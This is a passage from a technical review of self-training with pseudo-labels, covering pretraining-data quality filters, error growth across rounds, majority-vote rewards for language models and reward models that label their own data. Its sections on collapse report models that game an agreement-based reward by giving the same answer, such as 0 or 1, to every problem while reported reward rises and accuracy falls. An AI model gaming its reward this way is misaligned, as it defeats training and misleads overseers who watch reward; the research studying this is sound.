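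The classifier's score depends on the ratio of how common a type of text is in the positive set to how common it is in the crawl. Suppose recipes make up 4% of the positive set and 2% of the crawl, while chemistry lessons make up 1% of the positive set and 0.1% of the crawl. The ratio is 2 for recipes and 10 for chemistry lessons, so the classifier scores chemistry lessons higher, even though the positive set contains four times as many recipes.

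The filter therefore favours seeds that look least like the rest of the web. When the researchers divided one positive set into ten parts by score, stricter filtering steadily improved predictions only on the highest-scoring parts and made predictions much worse on the lowest. They argue that this preference helps because seeds that resemble the crawl are probably worse. That would make the method fairly tolerant of contaminated positives, but it would also discard good seeds written in an ordinary style.

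The filter can also learn something irrelevant. Documents in OpenOrca, an instruction dataset used as a positive set, are shorter than those in the crawl, so the classifier learned to score short documents higher. Selecting OpenOrca documents by length didn't remove the bias until the researchers also matched the lengths of the crawl documents they used as negatives. They found this error because length is easy to measure, and a preference for a tone or a point of view would be harder to notice.

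Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether the score measures quality at all. They divided the crawl into bands by score and trained a model on each band. Models trained on middling bands predicted the top 5% of text better than a model trained on that top 5%, possibly because the middling text was more varied.

Nait Saada and colleagues also tested a "high-quality set" that was the top 20% of the crawl, as ranked by a filter trained on OpenOrca. They used it as the positive set for a second filter and kept the top 1%. They report that filtered text can be better for training than the high-quality set, with an accuracy of 53.8% compared with 50.1%. The result supports stricter filtering, but it doesn't show that a filter can beat a large collection of text that people chose.

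### Redrawing the seeds

A filter that captures a stable idea of quality should produce about the same result when trained on a different sample from the same positive set. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) tested this in four languages. They trained a filter, redrew its positive and negative examples at random, and trained it again. They then trained a language model with a billion parameters on the text each filter selected. The table shows the models' average benchmark accuracy.

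| Language | No filter | First draw | Second draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 39.5% | 40.9% | 40.1% |
| Spanish | 36.4% | 37.5% | 38.4% |
| Chinese | 40.2% | 41.9% | 41.8% |
| Arabic | 37.1% | 37.1% | 37.3% |

In French, filtering raised accuracy by 1.35 percentage points with the first draw of examples, but redrawing them removed more than half of that gain. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference could be chance variation in training the language model. Changing the random seed for that training moved French accuracy by only about 0.3 points, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more, though one repeat is too few to be sure.

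Using all the available French positives didn't solve the problem. It gave 40.5%, slightly less than the first draw. Turki and colleagues suspect that the full set includes more weak examples, which would be a case of contaminated positives.

The share of pages kept also matters. Developers have to choose it without knowing how much of the crawl is good, which is the class-prior problem again. With a filter trained on many languages, keeping 15% of the French pages instead of 10% raised accuracy from 40.6% to 42.1%, a bigger gain than came from using the original French filter instead of no filter.

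A filter trained only on Nordic languages reached 41.5% on French, above the French filter's 40.9%. This could mean that good writing shares features across languages. But the positive sets also share formatting, such as Wikipedia markup and instruction templates, and the researchers can't tell whether the filter learned those features or the formatting. Redrawing the French examples also changed the score by more than the 0.6-point gap between the two filters.

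### Choosing seeds by trial

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-FineWeb*, tried to make the choice of seeds less subjective. They took a nearly trained language model and continued training it on a mixture containing 30% candidate seed text. If its benchmark scores improved, they accepted the candidates as positives. Each test took about 110 GPU hours, compared with 1,200 for training a small model from scratch.

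The accepted seeds included textbooks, instruction data, web pages and text that language models had written or rated. This variety seems to have reduced bias in document length. An earlier English filter, whose seeds were pages that a language model had rated highly, favoured long documents, while the OpenOrca filter favoured short ones. The new English filter selected documents closer in length to those in the original crawl.

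To improve the filter, the researchers then used the first classifier, trained on the chosen seeds, to sort more pages into good and bad. They added these pages to the training data for a second classifier and repeated the process to train a third. Average accuracy on nine English benchmarks was 42.3% without a filter and 44.8%, 45.9% and 45.7% with the first, second and third classifiers. On two Chinese benchmarks, the averages were 34.7%, 35.2% and 34.7%, so the gain from the second round disappeared in the third.

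These changes are small enough that chance could explain some of them, but they don't suggest that further rounds would keep helping. Wang and colleagues conclude that the classifier's quality depends mainly on the choice of seeds. Keeping only the pages that several classifiers accepted worked better, raising the English average to 46.3%. But requiring agreement can't remove a preference that all the classifiers learned from similar seeds.

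The same filter helped select the training data for a released model with 8 billion parameters. *MiniCPM4* (2025), the MiniCPM Team's report on that model, describes the repeated rounds as continuously improving the classifier and doesn't mention that the third round had failed to help. The team also had other language models edit and restructure pages that the filter selected, to produce synthetic training text. A preference in the original seeds could therefore reach the new model through both the pages the filter kept and the synthetic text based on them.

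## Models trained on their own guesses

In self-training, a classifier labels most of its own training data. After the payments company's first classifier labels the million unchecked accounts, the company keeps the pseudo-labels with the highest confidence, trains a new classifier on those and the seeds, and repeats the process.

This can work because the pool contains patterns that the seeds lack. Suppose the seeds show that accounts making dozens of small purchases overnight are usually fraudulent. In the pool, many such accounts also share a phone number with other accounts, so the next classifier can learn to use shared phone numbers to catch fraudulent accounts that never buy anything at night. Mistakes spread in the same way. If the first classifier wrongly flags customers who use parcel-forwarding addresses, and many of those customers buy cameras, the next classifier may start to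 flag camera buyers.

### When errors shrink and when they grow

A simple formula for the error rate from one round to the next is

next error = *a* × current error + *b*

Here *a* is the average number of errors each current error causes in the next round, and *b* is the rate of errors that would appear even if every current label were right.

If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.03, an error rate of 10% falls to 8%, then 7%, then 6.5%, and settles at *b*/(1 − *a*), or 6%. A loop that starts with a 2% error rate also settles at 6%, so careful seed labels would give the company only a temporary advantage. If *a* is 1.2 and *b* is 0.01, an error rate of 10% rises to 13%, then 16.6%, then 20.9%. The formula must eventually fail here, because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

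A short test could favour the loop that does worse later. Starting from perfect labels, the growing loop has an error rate of 1% after one round, compared with 3% for the healing loop. By the fifth round, the growing loop's error rate is 7.4% and the healing loop's is 5.8%.

*a* can exceed 1 because wrong labels can lead the next classifier to mislabel other cases. For example, ten wrongly flagged camera buyers might lead it to flag all ten again and two more like them. Without these new errors, each round could only copy or repair existing wrong labels, and *a* would never exceed 1.

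### Confirmation bias

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020), found two ways to make image classifiers less likely to overfit to their own wrong labels. One was to train on blends of two images and their labels, which discourages extreme confidence. The other was to include a minimum number of human-labelled images in every training batch. This second method relies on the human labels being right, so with contested seeds it would repeat the seeds' mistakes in every batch.

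The usual safeguard, a confidence threshold, works well against errors the classifier is unsure about. Suppose the fraud team marked every seed with a forwarding address as fraud. In a pool of 10,000 accounts, 1,000 use such addresses, and 900 of those are legitimate. The classifier flags all 1,000 with near certainty, and it also mislabels 450 of the other 9,000 accounts, so its error rate is 13.5%.

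The company now keeps only pseudo-labels with at least 95% confidence. This leaves all 1,000 accounts with forwarding addresses and, say, 5,400 others, 54 of which are mislabeled. The threshold removes 396 of the 450 scattered errors but none of the 900 that follow the team's rule. The error rate among the remaining labels is 14.9%, higher than before.

Retraining can also make the threshold less strict in effect. Once the classifier has trained on a doubtful account labeled as a definite fraud, it will usually score that account and similar ones higher. More of them then pass the threshold in the next round, even though there is no new evidence about them.

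### What the theory assumes

Some proofs show that self-training can improve a classifier. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2021), Wei, Shen and colleagues assume that any small set of cases within a class has a neighbourhood at least *c* times its size, and they train the new classifier to give neighbouring cases the same label. A small set of wrongly labelled cases then has many correctly labelled neighbours, which can outweigh the errors.

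Under these assumptions, the new error rate is at most 2/(*c* − 1) times the old one, plus a term for neighbouring cases that belong to different classes. For example, if *c* is 5 and the first classifier mislabels at most a fifth of any class, the first term is half the old error rate. But a group that shares a wrong label can break one of these assumptions. If accounts with forwarding addresses mostly resemble one another, their neighbourhood is hardly larger than the group itself, and few correct labels are close enough to outweigh the wrong ones.

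Other results show that errors can multiply. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied data that change a little at a time, as when fraudsters adjust their methods each month and the company retrains on its own pseudo-labels. Their bound on the classifier's loss grows by a factor of at least 2 with each shift, so a loss of 0.01 could reach 0.32 after five shifts. The bound describes a worst case, but they also constructed data on which the loss does grow exponentially. In their experiments, however, retraining after each small shift worked far better than adapting to the final data in one jump.

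Wang, Li and Zhao (2022) later proved a bound for the same method under different assumptions, in which each shift adds to the error instead of multiplying it. The payments company can't determine from either bound which kind of growth to expect, and would need reference labels from several rounds to find out.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Majority-vote rewards apply self-training to language models. Since the current model votes on each label, every training step is a new round of self-training.

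Suppose each new version of a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly as often as a majority vote of five samples from the previous version did. Over three new versions, a model that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 68%, 81% and then 95%, while one that starts at 40% falls to 32%, 19% and then 5%.

The early results were mostly good. Zuo and colleagues' test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on the test questions. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 32.7% to 73.0%. A small Llama model went from 4.4% to 40.0%.

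These models learned to do more than repeat their most common answers. Wilson and colleagues point out that, in one of Zuo and colleagues' tests, a single response after training was right more often than a vote of 64 responses before training. Wilson and colleagues also ran their own experiment on 66 hard problems for which the model's majority answer was wrong. After 20 steps of training on other problems, the majority answer was correct for 13 of them. However, Qwen models have also improved with rewards unrelated to correctness, so part of such gains may have little to do with the votes.

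### Collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for longer and compared majority votes with correct answers as labels. On two sets of training problems, votes worked about as well as correct answers and roughly doubled the model's original accuracy on competition problems it had not seen. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose just as fast with votes as with correct answers. With votes, it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while training with correct answers kept improving the model.

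The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed. The model had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the maximum reward because the reward is based on whether the model's answers agree with each other.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit majority voting by answering "0" to every maths problem. In April 2026, Rahman, Shen and colleagues reported in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that a model had done this with science questions. The model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved for a while and then collapsed after about 500 steps. Two of its responses earned the full reward even though they gave 0 as the final answer. In one, the model had correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose. In the other, it had derived the right formula for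 the maximum speed of a wheel.

In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed to answering 1. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose correct answer is 1. Meanwhile, its average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going well.

A collapsed model is unlikely to recover on its own. The training algorithms in these studies compare each response's reward with the average for the same problem. When all the responses agree, every reward equals the average, so the algorithm does not favor any response over another.

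The same effect can protect a model that trains on only a few problems. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 questions of one competition, it soon gave a consistent answer each time it tried nearly any given question. Its accuracy stayed high, and the researchers suspect that it stopped learning before it could find the shortcut of giving every problem the same answer. With thousands of problems, the model's attempts at some of them always disagree, so it keeps learning and can find the shortcut, which removes all the disagreements.

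Some models are more prone to collapse than others. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, only a model specialised in maths improved steadily when trained on majority votes. A general Llama model did not, but a version of it learned well from votes after further training on 52 billion tokens of maths text and on worked solutions with their full reasoning. Solutions without the reasoning didn't have this effect. The researchers conclude that what a model learns before training on votes largely determines whether that training will succeed.

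### Harder problems and weaker majorities

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* found that the share of problems with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. The gains from training shrink accordingly. On the easiest level of MATH-500, majority-vote training raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy from 25.9% to 95.0%, but on the hardest level it raised accuracy only from 22.3% to 47.0%.

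On hard problems, correct answers are rare and wrong ones vary, so a wrong answer can win with a small share of the votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that GRPO, a common training algorithm, makes the damage worse. GRPO gives each response an advantage equal to its reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation. If a share *f* of the responses match the winning answer, each of them gets an advantage of √((1 − *f*)/*f*). This is 0.58 when 24 of 32 responses agree and 2.65 when only 4 do, so each matching response gets more than four times the weight when the vote is much less reliable.

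The paper's remedy is to reward the majority answer only when it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead. Shafayat and colleagues tried a similar idea, training a model on the third of the DAPO dataset with the strongest majorities. The model kept improving over three passes through the data and reached about the same accuracy as a model trained with correct answers on all of DAPO.

Both remedies are confidence thresholds, so they depend on agreement being a sign of correctness. This was a reasonable assumption for the original model, but it no longer holds if the model starts giving the same answer to everything. If Shafayat and colleagues select problems using the original model's votes, their method has an advantage, because later training can't change which problems qualify.

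### How errors that cancel can end in collapse

Wilson and colleagues found that the errors in majority votes largely cancel within a single update. Shafayat and colleagues trained their model for far longer, which partly explains why they saw these collapses despite this cancellation. But a slow build-up of the same errors is probably not the whole explanation. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues measured, the combined error grew more slowly than the combined update from correct labels. If that trend continued, the model would not collapse.

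A more likely explanation is that the errors become more alike during training. At first, the wrong answers differ from problem to problem, perhaps 12 on one and 7/3 on another, and their effects on the model have little in common. If the model starts to favour 0 on many problems, the wrong votes all reward the same habit, and a larger batch can't cancel the error. Wilson and colleagues' runs ended too early to test this, but they contain a possible warning sign. The gap between the model's reward and its accuracy widened from 9 to 15 percentage points with majority votes, but stayed at 9 or 10 with correct labels.

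Small batches may also have contributed. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems per update, and Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared signal from correct labels starts to dominate only at about 40 or 50 per update. But Rahman and colleagues used 64 problems and still saw collapses.

Fixing the labels can also prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every problem and kept those labels throughout training, which was much more stable and led to similar accuracy. However, Wilson and colleagues found that old votes delivered much less of the correct update than new ones. Both findings can be true, because old votes may teach the model less at each step, but the model can't change them by agreeing with itself.

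Labels from a different model offer similar protection. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) makes this argument for speech recognition, where one model's transcripts are used to reward another. If a transcript contains a wrong word, training reinforces it only when the second model also produces that word. If each attempt has a 2% chance of doing so, a group of eight has about a 15% chance of including the wrong word. Otherwise, all eight lose the same amount of reward, and the mistake has no effect. The paper calls this "self-limiting rather than self-correcting". A majority vote lacks this protection because a wrong label is the answer the model gives most often.

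### Choosing which labels to correct

Using correct labels only to decide when to stop training requires the fewest of them. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and chose the version of the model that scored best on them. That version was also close to its best on the other test sets. Stopping there avoids the collapse but can't improve the model beyond its peak.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong votes cause the collapse. They trained models on majority votes, then repeated the training with every wrong vote removed. The models trained on all the votes improved and then collapsed, and the votes became less accurate before the sharp drop. Removing the wrong votes kept training stable. This is strong evidence that wrong votes cause the collapse, but removing them isn't a practical remedy because identifying them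 requires the correct answers.

The researchers then asked which answers a developer should buy if they can afford only some of them. They compared the advantages GRPO would give the responses under the voted label with those it would give under the correct one. They call the distance between the two lists the corrective advantage gap and use it to measure how misleading the vote is.

Suppose the model answers a problem eight times, with four responses giving the same wrong answer, three giving the right answer and one giving something else. The gap is 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7, because the vote penalises three responses that training should reward. If none of the other four responses is right, the gap is only 2.8. The vote still rewards a mistake, but even with the correct label there would be no right answer to reinforce. If the majority is right, the gap is zero and buying the label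 would be a waste.

Computing the gap requires the correct answer, so the researchers trained two small classifiers to estimate the gap from signs such as the distribution of answers and the length of responses. Their method, CARE, obtains correct answers for the 20% of problems where it predicts they will help most. It keeps the majority votes that look most reliable and discards the rest. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for Qwen3 models of three sizes, in billions of parameters.

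| Training labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Votes, with a random 20% corrected | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Votes, with the 20% most uncertain corrected | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| CARE, with a chosen 20% corrected | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| Correct labels for everything | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

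CARE closed 88% of the gap between majority votes and full supervision for the largest model, 71% for the smallest and 55% for the middle one. Correcting a random 20% of the problems made almost no difference. The same was true of correcting the problems with the most scattered answers, a standard way to choose, because this leaves the model's confident mistakes in place.

CARE succeeds partly because it chooses well and partly because it discards more than half of the problems. It keeps votes for only 10% of them with the smallest model and 25% with the others. The other methods kept a majority vote for every problem they didn't correct, so voted labels outnumbered corrected ones four to one. Their results improved when the researchers removed the voted labels and trained on the corrected 20% alone.

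Developers can also check answers without buying labels. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that rewards become more prone to correlated errors as they rely less on independent evidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds some of that evidence by having a second model turn each response into a short program and run it. A response gets extra votes if its answer matches the program's result. With five votes for each verified response, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on a hard competition rose to 20.8%, compared with 15.8% for ordinary majority voting.

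The checker was right only about 73% of the time, and giving verified responses extra votes worked better than discarding all the unverified ones. On logic puzzles, ordinary majority voting lowered a model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while voting with the help of a logic solver raised it to 78.5%. All these methods need problems whose answers someone can look up or a program can check, and many contested labels have no such answer.

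## Reward models that label their own training data

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer that a program can check. For example, two explanations of a tax rule may both be correct, and the developer wants to know which one people prefer. Developers therefore train chatbots with reward models, which learn from people's comparisons of pairs of responses. Human comparisons are expensive, so some developers also have the reward model label new pairs and then train it on those labels.

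### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that a person chooses A is

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

The model gives response A a 50% chance of being chosen over response B if their scores are equal, 73% if A leads by 1, and 95% if A leads by 3. The Bradley-Terry loss for a comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the person chose. If A leads by 1, the loss is 0.31 when the person chooses A and 1.31 when the person chooses B. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average loss.

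Suppose 100 people compare a short answer with a detailed one, and 60 choose the short one purely on taste. The model's average loss is lowest when it predicts a 60% chance that a person chooses the short answer, which means scoring that answer ln(60/40), or 0.41, higher than the detailed one. The loss is then 0.673, barely below the 0.693 from giving every response the same score, and more comparisons would not reduce it.

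A lead of 0.41 doesn't show why people were split. The lead would be the same if all 100 people leaned slightly towards the short answer, or if they all preferred it and 40% of the labels were random mistakes. In both cases, the short answer is right for everyone. If the split is a matter of taste, 40 people want something else, and the scores don't identify them.

Scores based on taste can also give wrong predictions for new pairs. Suppose 60% of people always prefer the shorter of two answers and 40% always prefer the longer. A short answer then beats a medium one 60 to 40, and the medium one beats a long one by the same margin. A model trained on these pairs adds the two score gaps together and predicts that 69% of people will choose the short answer over the long one, when only 60% would.

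Training the chatbot then makes the split much more lopsided. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the standard objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting chatbot, with the penalty's strength set by a number *β*. If the starting chatbot writes short and detailed answers equally often, the objective is highest when the odds of a short answer are *e*<sup>0.41/*β*</sup> to 1. The chatbot then writes the short answer 60% of the time with *β* at 1, and 98% of the time with *β* at 0.1. Wolf and colleagues set *β* at 0.0001, which would eliminate the detailed answer almost completely.

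### How often people disagree

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* found that pure error accounted for less than a quarter of the disagreement in the preference datasets it examined. At a disagreement rate of 30%, people disagreed on at least 22 of every 100 examples for some other reason.

The accuracy of reward models gives indirect evidence. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) compared reward models with human votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between responses from two chatbots. The best models matched 67.7% of the votes. Some of the mismatches must be the models' mistakes, but a model that gives each response a single score can't match every vote when voters want different things.

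In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing who is choosing helps predict their choices. On human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, a single Bradley-Terry model for everybody correctly predicted 63.2% of held-out choices, while their personalised model predicted 70.7%. On a smaller set of votes by 38 active Chatbot Arena users, the single model scored 80.3% and the personalised model 83.0% for the users in the main training data. The two methods also differ in other ways, so differences in taste may not explain the whole gap.

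Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, used 10,000 comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. Mixing these with human comparisons could make a reward model worse, especially when there were few human comparisons.

### Self-training with written reasons

Self-training can turn a split in human preferences into near-unanimity before anyone trains a chatbot. Suppose a reward model learns from 10,000 human comparisons that favour short answers 60 to 40. It then labels 10,000 similar pairs, and because the short answer always scores higher, it labels the short answer as better every time. In the combined data, 80% of labels favour short answers, and their lead in score, measured in log-odds, grows from 0.41 to 1.39.

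A confidence threshold of 75% would exclude pairs that the model labels with 60% confidence in the first round, but it would admit them after retraining raised that confidence to 80%.

In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) used self-training to build a reward model that writes out its reasons before naming the better response. They first trained a separate "preference-proving" model to read a pair of responses and its label and write an argument for the label. They trained it on 40,500 comparisons from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people also explained their choices. This model then wrote arguments for a million labelled comparisons from other public datasets, and the researchers trained the first version of GRAM-R² on the results.

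The researchers then ran three rounds of self-training. In each round, GRAM-R² labelled 750,000 new examples from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. They took majority votes over repeated runs, removed malformed outputs and kept the 500,000 most confident labels. The preference-proving model wrote an argument for each label, and the researchers retrained GRAM-R² on all the data collected so far. Finally, they trained it on the human explanations in HelpSteer3.

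The preference-proving model argues for whichever label it receives, even a wrong one. It writes four arguments for each pair, and the researchers keep the one with the highest value of

−log *p*(argument given the pair and label) / log *p*(argument alone)

For example, an argument with a log-probability of −50 in context and −100 alone scores −0.5. A more generic argument, with −60 and −70, scores −0.86 and ranks lower. This scoring selects arguments specific to the pair, but a specific argument can still support the wrong response.

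GRAM-R² with 8 billion parameters reached 85.7% accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models can ignore differences in style. The same base model, trained on the same million labels without written reasons, scored 79.2%. On JudgeBench, the figures were 81.0% and 76.9%. The written reasons seem to account for most of the gain. Self-training without them reached 80.4% on RM-Bench, only 1.2 points above the model with no self-training.

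The test labels come from the benchmarks, not from GRAM-R², so the gains don't just reflect the model's consistency with its own labels. But every model trained on the million labels scored between 86% and 93% on JudgeBench's knowledge questions, while no other model in the comparison exceeded 80%. This could mean that the training data overlaps with the test and that the absolute scores are too high. An overlap would matter less when comparing models trained on the same labels.

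Filtering to 500,000 pseudo-labels per round gave better results than keeping 700,000 or 300,000. The researchers attribute the worse results at 700,000 to noise. They ran the self-training once, with the 8-billion-parameter model, and reused the resulting data to train a 3-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's accuracy on RM-Bench was 83.8%, compared with 77.1% without the extra data and reasons. Any rule-following errors in the pseudo-labels could therefore have reached both models.

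### Keeping a record of earlier labels

ConsistRM adapts majority-vote rewards to reward models. The model compares the same two responses eight times, and each verdict counts as +1 for one response or −1 for the other. Liang and colleagues add the average of these verdicts to the average of all the labels the pair received in earlier rounds, and use the sign of the total as the new label.

Suppose five of eight new verdicts favour response B, for an average of +0.25, but the pair's three earlier labels were A, A and B, for an average of −0.33. The total is −0.08, so the label is A despite the narrow new majority for B. Counting earlier labels prevents sudden swings, but it also makes early mistakes harder to correct. If every earlier label was wrong and all eight new verdicts are right, the total is zero and the pair earns no reward in that round.

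The method also gives a small bonus to critiques that resemble the model's other critiques of the same pair. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 70.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with human labels | 69.8% | 72.5% |
| Majority votes | 69.5% | 71.7% |
| ConsistRM without the critique bonus | 70.3% | 72.2% |
| ConsistRM | 71.0% | 73.5% |

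Without the bonus, ConsistRM's labels worked about as well as human ones, slightly better for the smaller model and slightly worse for the larger. When Liang and colleagues removed the record of earlier labels, the larger model's accuracy fell to 70.4%, lower than before training. The benchmarks' labels come from sources such as human votes and GPT-4 ratings checked by people, so these results don't measure agreement with ConsistRM's pseudo-labels.

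The pseudo-labels also improved during training, matching the human labels in HelpSteer3 80% of the time at the start and 91.5% after 320 steps. Agreement would have fallen if errors had compounded. Removing the wrong pseudo-labels and retraining barely changed the final result (73.3% instead of 73.5%), whereas removing wrong votes on maths problems had prevented a collapse.

Liang and colleagues used human labels to choose the training pairs for ConsistRM, although they describe the method as free of human annotation. They dropped every pair on which all eight of the untrained model's verdicts matched the human label, which left about 12,000 pairs for the larger model. A developer without human labels could not apply this filter, so the results don't show how ConsistRM would perform on an unlabelled pool.

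### Going back to the human labels

PerSPL trains a reward model that adjusts to each user, using as few as 25 comparisons per user in the main training data. It supplements these by labeling single responses that nobody has rated. The Bradley-Terry loss makes this difficult because it depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Xu and colleagues give the example of one prompt whose responses score 101 and 100, and another whose responses score 1 and 0. Both pairs are in the right order, but any cutoff that accepts the better response to the second prompt also accepts the worse response to the first.

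PerSPL therefore adds a penalty on the square of each pair's average score, which would pull both pairs towards 0.5 and −0.5. It then fits a curve for each user that converts a score into the probability that the user would choose the response. It fits this curve only to the user's own human comparisons, so pseudo-labels can't directly shift the scale. With a threshold of 80%, a response with a probability above 80% gets a positive label, one below 20% gets a negative label, and the method skips the rest.

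Each new round starts by resetting the reward model's parameters to random values and training it on the human comparisons and the latest pseudo-labels. At the end of the round, new pseudo-labels replace the old ones. A mistake can still survive if the new model learns it from the previous round's labels.

The restart also covers only a small scoring layer. The language model underneath comes from an existing reward model and stays fixed, so PerSPL would keep any bias in how that model represents a response. The calibration curves use the same comparisons that trained the scores, so a model that had memorised those comparisons would look better calibrated than it is.

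Training on unlabelled responses without the penalty on average scores lowered accuracy for users in the main training data by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points across four tests. Adding the penalty turned this loss into a gain of 0.5 to 1.8 points.

The gain from unlabelled responses also depends on which chatbots produced them. In an experiment with simulated users and 20% of the labels flipped at random, the gain was 3.2 points when they came from the same chatbots as the labelled responses and 0.7 points when they all came from other chatbots.

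Xu and colleagues also tested higher flip rates. PerSPL's lead over the strongest rival method was largest, at 6.7 points, when half the labels were flipped. But labels flipped at that rate contain no information, so the lead can't come from learning what users prefer.

On the Reddit and Chatbot Arena data, the test labels are held-out choices by real people, who also supplied the labels used to train the model or adapt it to them. This is the right test of whether a model has learned a person's taste, but it can't reveal a mistake the person makes consistently, such as trusting any answer that cites a source.

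### When models overrule people

Other pipelines change human labels that models disagree with. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for responses about images. They started with 470,000 pairs of their own and added five public datasets. Some of the public labels came from AI models, but people had ranked the responses in one dataset, MM-RLHF.

Several reward models vote on how strongly they favour the response labelled as better in each public pair. A negative result means they favour the other response, and the researchers flip the labels of the most negative half of these pairs. The researchers then keep every pair whose label agrees with their own latest reward model. A panel of AI models sees each remaining pair in both orders and relabels it by majority vote, and the researchers discard ties.

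This procedure works well if the disputed labels are careless mistakes, but it can erase a minority view. Suppose 1,000 labels favour short answers 60 to 40, and the reward models score the short answer higher every time. All 400 labels from people who wanted detail would count as suspect. The researchers would flip 200 of them and send the other 200 to the panel. If the panel chose the short answer for 180 of those, only 20 of the original 400 labels would survive. The split would go from 60–40 to 98–2, and the lead for short answers, measured in log-odds, would grow from 0.41 to 3.89.

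The table shows how the corrections affected accuracy on three benchmarks.

| Training data | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | All 6,128 test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial pairs | 79.1% | 79.3% | 84.7% | 79.4% |
| With uncorrected public data | 77.9% | 74.2% | 92.9% | 75.5% |
| After one round of correction | 82.1% | 79.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| After two rounds | 83.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% | 80.5% |

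Adding the uncorrected datasets lowered overall accuracy by almost 4 points, which is good evidence that they contain many bad labels. Adding the corrected versions instead raised accuracy by about 1 point over the initial pairs alone.

The exception is MM-RLHF-RewardBench, where uncorrected data did better. This benchmark comes from the same project as the dataset that people ranked by hand, so the corrections may have removed something those people valued. The evidence is weak, because the benchmark has only 170 items and the difference is six items.

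The researchers removed training examples that overlapped with the benchmarks. But a benchmark with one correct answer per pair can't measure the loss of a minority view, because it counts a minority choice as an error. A pipeline that deleted every such choice would score higher.

### New outside labels in every round

Wolf and colleagues studied a loop in which each round adds labels from a source other than the reward model being trained. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, called the gold model, took the place of human labellers. In each of four rounds, it compared pairs of responses that the current chatbot had written to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these labels, usually with 70 million parameters, and then trained the chatbot to maximise the smaller model's score. They repeated nearly every set-up eight times.

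This process risks overoptimisation, in which the chatbot finds responses that the small model overrates, so its score on the small model keeps rising while its gold score stalls or falls. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the chatbot had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at the same distance as long as the chatbot restarted from its original version each round.

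Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results, ahead of using only the newest comparisons or a fixed-size sample. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, although combining their scores came close to pooling with larger reward models. Restarting the chatbot each round was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous chatbot and used a fixed-size sample, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round.

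Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The errors shrank because the gold model labelled the responses that the small model had overrated. A reward model that labelled those responses itself would probably overrate them again.

The gold model supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so the test couldn't reveal a bias in the gold model. Because the gold model acts as a single labeller with fixed preferences, the experiment can't show what repeated rounds do when labellers are split 60 to 40.

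### Position, length and agreement

A reward model's average accuracy can rise while a specific bias gets worse, so some studies measure biases separately. Liang and colleagues tested position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of its order. They counted a verdict as correct only if the model chose the right response in both orders. On RewardBench, Qwen3-4B scored 69.7% before training, 71.4% after training on human labels and 74.2% after self-training with ConsistRM. Self-training reduced this bias, although the figures compare only the start and end of training.

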